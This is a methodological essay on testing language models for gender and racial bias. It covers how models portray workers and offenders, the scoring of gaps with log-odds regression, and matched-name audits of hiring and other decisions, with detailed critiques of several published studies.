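The list of categories also affects the result. For gender, a coder needs at least "man", "woman", "non-binary" and "not stated". The last two are easy to confuse because "they" can refer to a non-binary person or to someone whose gender the writer left open. OccuGender puts both into one category, so a rise in that category could mean more non-binary characters or more characters whose gender isn't stated. Explicitly non-binary characters may be rare unless requested. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that none of 22 models used a neopronoun, such as "xe", for any job without being asked. The labor-force table has no figure for non-binary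 workers, so the tester can report the share of non-binary characters but can't calculate a gap.

Mirza and colleagues sorted offenders by race into Black, White and Asian, which leaves no category for someone whom a story describes only as Hispanic. Van der Linden and colleagues included Hispanic and allowed more than one label, as the government's survey effectively does, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of the profiles. The mismatch between single labels and the survey's overlapping columns therefore probably explains part of the 31-point average shortfall of White workers that the team reports. Allowing several labels is evidently not enough, so the form needs a separate field for Hispanic ethnicity and a "mixed" option for race.

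### Forced choices and refusals

Mirza and colleagues told their coders to answer 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, with no third option. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, of which 50 are about a man, 20 are about a woman and 30 don't state the engineer's gender. Among the stories that state a gender, 71% of the engineers are men. A coder who has to choose, and who assumes that engineers are men, will count the 30 unstated cases as men and report 80%. The extra 9 points reflect the coder's stereotype rather than the model's. The most informative report gives all three counts and the range that the unstated cases allow, which here is 50% to 80% men.

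Forcing the tested model to choose has a similar effect. Gao and Kreiss found that bias tended to look larger when they counted the pronouns models chose than when they looked at the probabilities behind the choice. A model that assigns "he" only a slightly higher probability than "she" can still choose "he" nearly every time. A forced answer may also conflict with what the model writes when it can answer at greater length. When Gan and colleagues required both a choice and an explanation, the two conflicted in 34% of responses. They don't treat either as the model's real view.

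Refusals are most likely to matter for crime prompts. If a model declines 40 of 100 requests to describe a robber and describes 30 of the other 60 robbers as Black, the Black share is 50% of the descriptions but only 30% of the requests. Studies should compare the 50% with a reference value, because a refusal doesn't portray anyone. They should also report the refusal rate alongside it, separately for each offense and wording. A model that refuses most requests about robbery but few about fraud may look balanced mainly because the sensitive cases are missing. Retrying until the model answers hides these refusals. Van der Linden and colleagues replaced malformed answers, but these were under 1% of the total, so replacing them could barely have changed the results.

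### Scoring the gaps

For each job, let m be the share of men in the model's answers and r the share of men in the reference, with n jobs in total. There are three common ways to summarize the gaps:

- Signed mean gap = Σ(m − r) / n
- Mean absolute gap = Σ|m − r| / n
- Root-mean-square gap = √(Σ(m − r)² / n)

Σ means the sum over all jobs. Positive and negative gaps cancel in the signed mean, so it shows whether the model favors men or women overall. The absolute mean is the average size of a gap, regardless of direction. The root-mean-square gap also measures size regardless of direction, but squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight.

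Here is an invented example with three jobs:

| Job | Men in the reference | Men in the model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| C | 10% | 4% | −6 points |

The signed mean is (15 + 0 − 6) / 3, or +3 points, which suggests a nearly unbiased model with a slight preference for men. The absolute mean is 21 / 3, or 7 points. The squares are 225, 0 and 36, with an average of 87, so the root-mean-square gap is 9.3 points. The absolute mean and root-mean-square gap show that the model is further off than the signed mean suggests, but they don't show that it made the mostly male job more male and the mostly female job more female.

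To see that, the tester can fit a line through the jobs. Percentages are awkward for this because they stop at 0 and 100, which leaves a job that is already 95% male little room to become more so. The usual solution is to convert each share to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share divided by its complement. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes ln(80/20) = 1.39, and 10% becomes ln(10/90) = −2.20. The line is then:

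ln(m / (1 − m)) = a + b × ln(r / (1 − r))

The intercept, a, shows the general shift. If it is above zero, the line predicts more than 50% men for a job that is evenly split in reality. The slope, b, measures exaggeration. A slope of 1 keeps the differences between jobs as they are, a slope above 1 stretches them, and a slope below 1 shrinks them.

In the example, the model's shares become log-odds of 2.94, 0 and −3.18, and the slope is about 1.7. Ignoring the intercept, this slope turns odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a man into about 10 to 1. The intercept is 0.38, so the line predicts 59% men for job B, although the model gave 50%. Three points are too few for a reliable line, and a real test should use dozens of jobs.

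The slope can be compared with 1 only if both sides are in log-odds. Van der Linden and colleagues use the ordinary percentage for the reference, so their raw slopes run from about 2 to 42, and they have to convert them before reading them as exaggeration. They also measure the general shift at the median job, which is about 36% female, instead of at an evenly split one. Averaged over all jobs, their models write slightly too many women, but at the median job the line for all four models together shows 6.1 points too few, so anyone who quotes a "shift" should say where on the line it applies.

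The number of jobs also limits how precisely the line can be estimated. For GPT-4's shift on women, van der Linden and colleagues report almost the same intercept from two methods, but the standard error is 0.23 with one and 0.006 with the other. With the larger error, the shift could easily be zero. However many profiles each job has, 41 jobs can hardly support the smaller error, which makes the shift look certain.

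Rank correlation compares only the order of the jobs. Chen and colleagues used a version called Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that the model and the reference put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. In the example above, tau is 1 despite the exaggeration. A model can therefore portray more women in every job and still keep the stereotyped order.

The other score, concentration, is the share of answers that fall into the most common group for a job, and it needs no reference value. At 100%, the model portrays the same group in every answer. For nursing, an all-female result is only 13 points from the labor-force share, so the gap alone could hide the complete absence of men.

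### Shares of zero

Models often give a job to one gender every time, and the log-odds are then undefined because zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add half a case to each side, so that 0 men and 100 women become 0.5 and 100.5, but the result then depends on the sample size. If job C in the example had no men, this adjustment would give a slope of about 2.3 with 100 stories but 3.7 with 10,000, although the shares are identical.

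Logistic regression on the counts is a better method because it estimates the same kind of line without taking the logarithm of an observed share. Even this fails if the model makes every worker a woman below some point on the scale and a man above it, because the slope then has no finite estimate. In that case, it is clearer to report how many jobs had only one gender. Reference shares can also be zero, which leaves their log-odds undefined. The 2025 labor-force table lists no women among brickmasons, so a tester who uses log-odds for the reference should drop that job or combine several years of data.

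A model that portrays no men in 100 stories may still portray them occasionally. If the true share of men were 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 stories would be 0.97^100, or a little under 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is at most about 3%. If there were no men in 10,000 stories, the limit would fall to about 0.03%.

### One wording or many

That limit applies only to the exact prompt the tester used. Ten thousand answers to "Write an inspiring story about a nurse" measure the model's response to that prompt very precisely, but they provide almost no evidence of how it would respond without the word "inspiring". More samples reduce the error due to chance but not any effect of the wording, which is the same in every sample.

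Gan and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changes when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. The answer changed in 6.3% of cases across three repeats of an identical question at temperature zero, and in 10.5% across three wordings with the same meaning. They also compared ways of dividing 200 answers per model among templates. The bias score was off by 10.6 points on average when all the answers came from a single template, compared with 1.9 points when they were spread at random over 360 templates.

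The second comparison overstates the effect of rewording alone, because the 360 templates also differ in task, assigned role and tone, and the "correct" score is the average over those same templates. Agreeing with a stereotype is also a different task from inventing a character. Using more wordings should still be worthwhile when a model invents characters, since spreading the same number of requests over them takes almost no extra work.

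Researchers can produce the wordings by splitting the prompt into parts and writing a few versions of each. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) combines three openings, three sets of instructions, three endings and two orders, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 versions of every prompt. It also warns against having a language model write the paraphrases, since they could carry that model's biases. The OccuGender templates came from ChatGPT, so they may carry its biases.

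A tester who can generate 1,000 stories per job would learn more from 50 stories for each of 20 prompt wordings than from 1,000 for one wording. The tester should then report the lowest and highest shares across the wordings along with the average. If a model makes 90% of its engineers men on average, but the share ranges from 55% to 100% depending on the wording, the range is more useful than the average.

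## What portrayal tests have found for jobs and crimes

Most of the evidence on how language models portray workers and offenders comes from two studies. Mirza and colleagues tested jobs and crimes in 2024, and van der Linden and colleagues later tested only jobs, on a much larger scale. Both studies used only one wording per subject, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### Workers in the 2024 stories

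Mirza and colleagues collected 100 stories for each of 20 jobs and six crimes from each of four models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. That made 8,000 stories about workers and 2,400 about offenders. The crimes were robbery, fraud, murder, drug offenses, drunk driving and vandalism. In the job prompt they asked for an inspiring story, and in the crime prompt they asked for the offender's race and gender so that the government could help. They then had the same four models code the stories, and compared the results with labor-force shares for jobs and FBI arrest shares for crimes.

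The headline results are deviations from the official data of 37% for gender in jobs, 54% for gender in crimes and 28% for race in crimes. Each figure is the average of the four models' scores, which are close together for jobs but vary widely for crimes:

| Deviation score | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in jobs | 38.87 | 33.32 | 36.75 | 38.87 | 36.95 |
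| Gender in crimes | 67.11 | 56.57 | 22.05 | 71.87 | 54.40 |
| Race in crimes | 45.31 | 18.92 | 23.54 | 24.12 | 27.97 |

GPT-4o's score for gender in crimes is less than a third of Llama's, so the 54% average describes neither model.

The paper calls the score a standard deviation from real-world data and gives no formula, but the gaps it lists for individual crimes point to one. GPT-4o's gaps for White offenders were 25 points for robbery, 31.2 for murder, about 14 for fraud, 7.5 for vandalism, 13 for drug offenses and 27.5 for drunk driving. Dividing the sum of their squares by five and taking the square root gives 23.6, almost exactly the 23.54 in the table. The same calculation gives 22.2 for Black offenders. Claude's score of 18.92 fits its gaps for White offenders, but its gaps for Black offenders would give at least 23.6. The score is therefore close to a root-mean-square gap, and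 the race row seems to cover only White offenders. If so, the 28% figure is a typical error in the White share and leaves out errors in the Black share.

Gemini and Llama also have the same job score to two decimal places, although their gaps for individual jobs differ. That could be chance, but a copying error seems more likely. Such an error would not change the average much, because an error of 8 points in one score moves the average by only 2 points.

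The results for individual jobs are more informative than the scores. Gemini and Claude both showed stereotype exaggeration in several jobs. Gemini made at most 5% of its nurses, receptionists, interior designers and cashiers men. Claude wrote no men as therapists, cashiers or customer service representatives, and made every butcher and farmer a man, although men hold only 72% to 73% of those two jobs.

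However, the models underrepresented men in several well-paid jobs held mostly by men. In Gemini's stories, men were 1% of software engineers, compared with 80% in the labor-force data that Mirza and colleagues used. They were 1% of lawyers, compared with 61%, and 6% of chief executives, compared with 69%. Claude wrote no male software engineers or chief executives. GPT-4o underrepresented men by more than 50 percentage points among lawyers, chief executives, police officers and software engineers, and Llama did so by 60 to 75 points among lawyers, chief executives, chefs and police officers.

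Mirza and colleagues interpret these results as progress toward fairness with a risk of overcompensation. "Progress" is too favorable a description of Gemini's results for software engineers. If 99 of 100 engineers in its stories are women, the stories are no more varied than if 99 were men, and their gender split is much further from that of the actual labor force.

### Offenders in the 2024 stories

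Women made up a far larger share of offenders in the crime stories than in arrest records. In Gemini's stories, about 96% of offenders were women for crimes other than murder. For murder, 47% were women, while men make up 88% of murder arrests. Llama's gender gaps were 60 to 75 percentage points for five of the crimes and about 43 for robbery.

All four models that Mirza and colleagues tested understated men's share of murderers by about 35 percentage points or more. If men are 88% of those arrested for murder, a model can overstate their share by at most 12 points. GPT-4o differed from the arrest figure by more than 35 points and Claude by at least 55, so both must have written too few men. This contradicts the paper's description of GPT-4o as over-portraying men and Claude as more balanced. Claude looks balanced only because it wrote too few men as murderers, robbers and fraudsters, and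 apparently too many as drunk drivers, drug offenders and vandals.

The crime prompt's mention of helping the offender may partly explain this, if it led the models to write sympathetic characters and such characters are more often women. But the same models also portrayed women in many jobs held mostly by men, so they may write about women more often whatever the subject.

The coding is less of a worry for gender. The form given to the coding models included a sample answer describing a 30-year-old man, which would push the labels toward men if it had any effect. People also reviewed the gender labels. The age of the reference data matters little too. The study used FBI arrest tables for 2019, in which men were 64% of those arrested for fraud and 74% of those arrested for drunk driving, and OpenCrime's shares for 2024 are similar, at 66.4% and 74.2%.

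The racial results are less clear because the paper contradicts itself. Mirza and colleagues write in one passage that all four models over-portrayed White offenders, but in the conclusion they make Gemini an exception. The detailed results support the conclusion. Gemini portrayed fewer White offenders than the arrest data would imply, with gaps of 31.7 points for robbery and 51.5 for drunk driving. Most likely, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama generally portrayed too many White and too few Black offenders relative to arrests, and Gemini did the reverse.

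The size of the error depended heavily on the crime. For robbery, Claude's gaps from the arrest figures were 0.7 points for White offenders and 3 for Black offenders, as close as could be expected from 100 stories. For murder, the gaps were 30 and 45 points. Black people account for between 55% and 65% of murder arrests in the rounded 2024 figures, so a 45-point shortfall would mean that at most about 20% of Claude's murderers were Black. That could still be more than the Black share of the population, 13.7%. "Too few" here means too few relative to arrests, which depend on policing as well as on who commits crimes.

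The coding is a bigger problem for race than for gender. The form included ethnicity as well as race, but the published categories are only Black, White and Asian. The form's sample answer was a Hispanic man whose race was White. If the coding models followed that example, some of the extra White offenders are Hispanic characters. The comparison with arrests might still be fair, because the FBI also counts many Hispanic arrestees as White, but a reader would not expect the White offenders to include Hispanic characters. The paper describes human review of the gender labels only, so if the models all tended to label characters of unclear race as White, the error could have gone unnoticed.

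The finding about women is therefore better supported than the finding about White offenders. Both need testing with a plainer prompt before anyone treats them as general tendencies of language models.

### Worker profiles from four companies

Van der Linden and colleagues asked four models for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France, partly to see whether models from different countries would differ. The stated sample sizes multiply to 1.27 million profiles, not the 1.5 million the paper reports, but either total is ample for measuring gender and racial shares.

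For most jobs, a model gave nearly every worker the same gender. In the median job, the more common gender made up 100% of the profiles for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. Even Gemini had 20 jobs in which one gender made up more than 90% of the profiles.

The gender that a model gave to most of the people in a job was usually the one that holds most of those jobs in reality. The majority was reversed in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, and 20 of those reversals turned a mostly male job into a mostly female one. Women are 23% of chefs in the 2023 labor-force data, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. It made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with real shares of 20% and 15%. In manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician,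 the profiles had a higher share of men than the real workforce.

The errors for race were larger. On average across jobs and models, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

These four shifts add up to −11 instead of about zero because the government's racial and Hispanic columns overlap, while the models gave nearly everyone a single label. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*, the four groups add up to 116% of all workers in 2025. This difference in counting accounts for about 11 points of the shortfalls, almost all of them in the White figure, so a fairer estimate of the White shortfall is about 20 points.

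The shortfall of Black workers barely depends on this overlap. Black people hold about 13% of non-farm jobs, so a 9-point shortfall means roughly two-thirds of the expected Black workers are missing. Those who do appear are mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

The errors were extreme for some jobs. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers, by about 48 percentage points, and Gemini made 99.9% of them Hispanic. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82. The housekeeper result fits an obvious American stereotype, and the biologist result arguably does too. The librarian result doesn't, which suggests that a model can heavily overrepresent one group in a job even without a familiar stereotype.

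### What the regression adds

Van der Linden and colleagues also fitted a line through the 41 jobs for each group. The table gives the shift, in percentage points, at the job with the median real share for that group.

| Shift at the median job | Women | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | −23.7 | −10.9 | +4.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | −44.3 | −10.8 | +6.8 | +12.6 |
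| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | −34.6 | −11.1 | +12.5 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | −17.7 | −10.6 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| All four together | −6.1 | −32.1 | −10.8 | +9.4 | +3.4 |

The Black column is the most consistent. About 11% of workers are Black at the median job, but the fitted share is below 1% for every model. The share is still only about 2% or less in the paper's ordinary fit, which doesn't give less weight to unusual jobs.

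The figures in the women column are much less reliable. Three models lean toward women by 7 to 11 points, yet the combined figure is −6.1, close to Gemini's. The method gives less weight to jobs far from the line, which probably include Gemini's female engineers and software developers. In the ordinary fit, the shifts are about +11 for GPT-4, +1 for Gemini, and +10 for both Mistral and DeepSeek. The −6.1 is therefore not good evidence that the models under-portray women. The significance levels for these shifts don't help, because they test whether a model's share differs from 50%, not from the labor-force share.

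In the Asian column, the average is 12 points too high even though GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek all write slightly too few Asian workers at the median job. The average is high because the models make nearly everyone Asian in a handful of jobs.

The slopes measure how much the models exaggerate the differences between jobs. The exaggeration looks larger in log-odds than on the paper's scale, where the gender slopes are 0.05 to 0.19 and zero means no exaggeration. Converted to log-odds at the median job, where 1 means no exaggeration, the slopes are about 1.6 for Gemini, 3.4 for GPT-4, 4.5 for Mistral and 6.4 for DeepSeek. At a slope of 3.4, doubling the real odds that a worker is a woman multiplies GPT-4's odds by more than ten. The ordinary fit gives lower slopes, from 1.1 for Gemini to 2.7 for DeepSeek. Every model except perhaps Gemini therefore exaggerates gender stereotypes substantially.

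For race, the combined slopes on the paper's scale are +2.10 for Asian workers, +1.13 for White, +0.43 for Hispanic and −0.89 for Black. Van der Linden and colleagues explain that the negative slope for Black workers reflects near-erasure, not the reduction in stereotypes that a literal reading would suggest. When a model portrays almost no workers as Black in most jobs, its line for Black workers is nearly flat.

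Unlike the other three models, Gemini spread workers over racial groups about as widely as they are spread in the real workforce. The usual measure of spread, entropy, runs from 0 when everyone belongs to one group to 2 when four groups are equal in size. Gemini averaged 1.26, against 1.32 for the labor-force data and between 0.62 and 0.83 for the other models. But Gemini also had the largest White shortfall of the four, so its racial shares were still unrealistic.

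Salaries were less stereotyped than the workers' identities. Across the 25 jobs with enough government data, men earn a median of $7,592 more than women. In the jobs for which a model generated both men and women, the median difference was zero for three models and $750 for Gemini. The models seem to base salary on the job, regardless of who holds it. Equal pay departs from the real figures but matches what many people think pay should look like, so whether it counts as a fault depends on which reference is used.

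### Why so many women

The two studies found the same broad gender pattern. Models portrayed care and service workers almost entirely as women and workers in most manual jobs as men, but they also portrayed workers in some male-dominated professions as women. Because the studies used different prompts, the wording of one prompt is less likely to explain the pattern. The word "inspiring" in the 2024 prompt could have produced the female software engineers, but Gemini 2.5 wrote 85% of software developers as women when the prompt asked only for a profile. In both studies, models also portrayed chefs, another male-dominated job, as women.

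*More of the Same*, by Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, also found that women outnumber men across occupations in generated personas and biographies. Spillner found that ChatGPT's stories had too many women in stereotypically female fields and in some stereotypically male ones, according to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a later study of AI-written animal stories.

The usual explanation, that companies overcorrected when they trained their models to avoid bias, fits some of these results but not all. Both of the large studies suggest it, and Gemini's ten reversals fit it, since Google has acknowledged tuning its image generator for diversity. But Gadhia and colleagues tested a base model, which lacks the further training that companies add before release. Corrections made after the initial training can't explain why this model assumed a higher share of women than the labor-force data in nearly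 all of 84 occupations, including some held mostly by men.

This result weakens the overcorrection explanation but doesn't rule it out. It covers only OLMo 3, and outsiders can't run the same check on the base models behind Gemini or GPT-4. Initial training may create a general lean toward women that some companies' later training strengthens. That would explain both the broad agreement between models and Gemini's unusually large number of reversals.

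The lean may also be specific to English. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares models with surveys of people in several countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and India. The models reproduce each country's gender patterns when asked directly, but favor men when they generate media in local languages. A baseline measured in English therefore can't be used for another language.

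Newer models still reproduce older stereotypes. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined the personas that twelve models invented. In nearly all of the models, women were more than 90% of the nurses, and in GPT-4.1 nano they were 100%. GPT-5 had the highest share of men, 12.0%, close to the 12.7% in the 2025 labor-force data. This shows that a model can portray a mostly female occupation without making everyone in it a woman, though matching the data for one occupation doesn't make GPT-5 accurate in general.

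The same study compared two smaller versions of GPT-5, using 10,000 personas from each. GPT-5 mini scored 1.134 on the study's bias scale, which counts as very high, and GPT-5 nano scored 0.779, near the bottom of the high range. People who reviewed the results noted that GPT-5 mini put men in technical roles and women in caring and creative ones, and gave non-binary personas few jobs outside IT and creative work. The two large studies could not have found the pattern for non-binary personas because they recorded workers only as men or women.

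Counting women also doesn't measure how a model describes them. A model could match women's share of chief executives in the labor force and still write more about their clothes than their decisions, while doing the opposite for men. Mickel and colleagues found that the models represent women and men differently even where women are the majority. In the GPT-3 stories that Lucy and Bamman studied, which *Neutrality Bites* also summarizes, descriptions of female characters centered on appearance, while male characters were associated with power.

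### How little is known about crime

Tests of how models portray offenders are much rarer. All the recent portrayal studies described above concern jobs or general personas, and no published text test of comparable size seems to have repeated the 2024 crime stories with newer models.

*Prompt Datasets to Evaluate LLM Safety* (Thota, 2024) aimed to establish a baseline for both crime and employment, using the same two government sources as Mirza and colleagues. The dataset description mentions race and gender patterns but gives no figures. Thota also proposes "fact-shot prompting", adding official statistics to the prompt to reduce bias. *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (Gorti, Chadha and Gaur, 2024) tested a related approach for jobs by giving labor data to seven models, and reports a substantial reduction in their bias scores. Such a method can bring answers closer to a chosen reference value,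 but for crime it would lead the model to reproduce arrest shares, including any effects of policing on those shares.

An older model showed the opposite tendency from the 2024 stories. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, strongly tended to make "the criminal" a man, for crimes ranging from shootings to cybercrime. It notes that men made up 73% of arrests in the United States in 2017. The report illustrates the tendency with sample texts, so it gives no percentage to compare with the later results. GPT-2 was also completing sentences, without a request to state the offender's gender or a reason for doing so. The change from male criminals to mostly female ones could come from the models, the prompts or both.

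Some evidence on race comes from the data used to train models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined a large collection of captioned images used to train AI systems. It compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the whole collection. Black people's share of the crime-related images was about 1.5 times their share of the whole collection (51% higher), and Middle Eastern people's share was about three times as high (206% higher).

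Three of the four text models in 2024 apparently wrote too few Black offenders relative to arrests, although they would be expected to write too many if they had learned similar associations. Later training to avoid racial stereotypes could explain the difference. So could the reference value, since the image study compares each group with its share of the collection and the story study compares it with arrests. The image study also found the largest increase for Middle Eastern people, a category that neither the 2024 crime stories nor the labor-force comparison includes.

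## Testing decisions with matched cases

In a decision test, the tester writes a file about one person, makes copies that differ only in the cue to the person's gender or race, asks the model for a decision on each copy, and compares the decisions within each pair.

### Building the file

The file should resemble what a model would receive in use. For hiring, that means a job posting and a résumé. For policing, it could be the transcript of an emergency call, with the model deciding how urgently to send officers. For the courts, it could be a summary of the charge, the evidence and the defendant's record, followed by a question about bail, guilt or punishment.

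Testers can adapt real documents or generate new ones. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a video interview transcript. Gao and colleagues generated their profiles from lists of schools and employers and attached them to 6,006 real job postings.

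Real documents contain details that a tester wouldn't think to invent, but they also contain traces of the original person. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife, and randomly assigned each applicant one of three similar Texas universities. They found that models could still infer applicants' race and gender from files without names and pronouns. Such traces can't create a gap by themselves, because they appear in every copy of the file, but they can contradict the new cue. A résumé that mentions a fraternity doesn't fit a woman's name, and the mismatch may weaken the effect the tester wants to measure.

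### Crossing files with cues

Every file should appear with every cue. Gaebler and colleagues made eight copies of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 6,408 copies. Crossing race with gender also shows whether a model treats a group such as Black men differently than you would expect from the separate race and gender gaps.

If some files appear with only some cues, a difference between the files can look like bias. This happened in a side test in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which studied how five models handled hiring, lending and medical triage. In the main test, all 12 résumés appeared under all 40 names. In the side test, which used reworded instructions, the schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker résumés. With one of the new wordings, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point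 scale, and those with White names averaged 3.43. But the résumés with Black names had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same résumés, the difference nearly disappeared.

### Names, pronouns and explicit statements

Names are the usual cue because almost every file contains one, and a single name can indicate both race and gender. The tester has to check that the chosen names do so reliably. Gaebler and colleagues took 100,000 names from North Carolina's public voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from them, and kept the 20 names that most strongly signaled each of their eight groups. Vohra and Ravikiran instead used names that other researchers had already validated.

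Neither check shows how the tested model interprets a name. Gaebler and colleagues therefore gave the finished applications to each model and asked for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. The exceptions came mainly from weaker models that refused or gave an unusable answer. This check should take place in a separate conversation so that it can't influence the hiring decision. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't run this check and acknowledge that small gaps in their results could mean the models recognized the names poorly.

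A name also suggests a person's class and age, and how foreign they are. If a model prefers "Emily" to "Lakisha", it may be reacting to race, the social class it associates with each name, or both. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that human employers were inferring class, but that finding may not hold for language models. A tester can add White names that are more common in poorer families. If these names do as badly as the Black names, class is a plausible explanation for the gap. To test the effect of seeming foreign, the tester can compare "Emily Zhang" with "Xiuying Zhang", since both names suggest a Chinese family but only the second suggests a recent immigrant.

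In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tried to separate some of these associations. They had small open models choose which of two first names better fitted a sentence, and estimated the effects of the names' gender, age, popularity and race. Gender mattered most, followed by age, popularity and race. This ranking probably doesn't carry over to hiring, because many of the sentences were about age, such as one about a 45th birthday. But the results do show that models respond to the generation a name suggests, so a tester who pairs a Black name popular in the 1980s with a White name popular in the 2010s would be testing age as well as race.

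Pronouns and titles are clearer cues to gender, but they don't indicate race, and résumés rarely contain them. They fit better in reference letters, interview transcripts and case summaries.

An explicit statement, such as "the applicant is a Black woman", leaves no doubt about the group and avoids most of the associations that come with a name. It also works for groups that have no distinctive names. However, it looks odd on a résumé and may make the purpose of the test obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which models responded more favorably to an explicit mention of race than to an indirect signal such as dialect. In crime files, explicit statements are more natural, since callers describe suspects and police forms record race.

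A baseline could test the same files with names that signal race and, separately, with explicit statements of race. If a gap appears only with the explicit statements, the names may be too weak a signal, or the model may be reacting to the mention of race itself.

### What to ask for

A yes-or-no question gives a result that is easy to understand, such as the share of applicants who get an interview. It also discards information, because a model may rate one candidate slightly lower and still accept both.

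A rating can reveal such small differences. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a priority from 1 to 5, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a hiring recommendation on the same scale, after a written summary of the candidate's qualifications. But a rating gap has no obvious practical meaning, since a difference of 0.05 points matters only if it moves people across an employer's cutoff.

Ranking resembles a recruiter's task when several people apply for one job, but it doesn't work well with identical applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names and permitted ties, the models tied them every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. If the tester forbids ties, the order may depend on where each candidate appears in the list.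 Vohra and Ravikiran solved this by having the models rank applications of different quality and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

For salaries and prison sentences, the tester can ask the model for an amount. Almost every file can then show a difference, measured in dollars or months. Bhetwal and colleagues describe a study by Nghiem and colleagues in which salary recommendations for equally qualified candidates varied by up to 5% between groups. Many pairs may still show no difference because models tend to give round numbers. A few very large amounts can also dominate the average, so the median difference is a useful check.

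Comparing sentence lengths can also mislead, because only convicted defendants receive a sentence. Suppose a model convicts Black defendants in some weak cases where it acquits White defendants, and gives short sentences in those cases. The extra convictions lower the average sentence for Black defendants, so the model could look lenient toward them. The tester can avoid this by stating in the case file that a court has already convicted the defendant, or by counting each acquittal as a sentence of zero.

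### Choosing files near the decision threshold

Suppose a model effectively scores each applicant out of 100, accepts everyone with at least 60, and adds two points for a White name. It would accept an applicant who scores 90 with a Black name and reject one who scores 20, and a White name would change neither decision. The name matters only for applicants who would otherwise score from 58 to just under 60. A test with only very strong and very weak résumés would therefore find no gap, even though the model adds two points for every White name.

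The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether the files are near the threshold. In the hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran, the models shortlisted 56% of applications. That could mean the decision was close for every résumé, or that the models always accepted seven of the 12 and always rejected the other five. The results look more like the second case, because the standard error of the racial gap was only 0.17 percentage points, while chance variation in that many independent decisions would give almost 3. So the names probably changed very few decisions, and the estimated gap of −0.2 points is weak evidence about how the models would treat borderline candidates.

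The threshold also differs from model to model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, acceptance rates for the same profiles ranged from 13% to 91%. A good procedure is to run the files without names first, then include some that each model accepts, some that it rejects, and many borderline files that it accepts under one reasonable wording but rejects under another. The tester should report the gap for the borderline files separately, because they are the most sensitive test but overstate the gap in an ordinary pool of applicants, where many cases are clear.

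### Placebo cues and planted gaps

A placebo cue is a change that shouldn't affect the decision. The tester might swap one White man's name for another, or change the applicant's hobby from hiking to chess. If the placebo produces a gap as large as the racial one, something other than race is probably responsible. Placebo pairs also show how often decisions change when they shouldn't. If 5% of pairs with two White names are discordant, a similar share in the racial test is no sign of bias, but the tester should still check whether those pairs lean in one direction.

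Testers can check whether the test would miss a real difference by planting a gap of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. For example, in a yes-or-no test with 24,024 pairs, changing about 240 decisions for Black names from yes to no should move the measured gap by one percentage point in favor of White names.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted four gaps in their triage rankings:

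| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero. The test could therefore detect a gap of 0.25 but could not reliably detect one of 0.10, and Vohra and Ravikiran were looking for an effect of only about 0.07. Planting a gap in the results also checks only the analysis, not whether the model registered the names, so the tester still needs to ask the model to identify the applicants' race and gender.

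### The paired gap and McNemar's test

For a yes-or-no decision, let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the White name got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black name did. The paired gap is:

gap = (b − c) / n

For accept-or-reject decisions, the paired gap equals the acceptance rate for White names minus the rate for Black names, because pairs with the same decision affect both rates equally. For ratings or salaries, the paired gap is the average difference within pairs.

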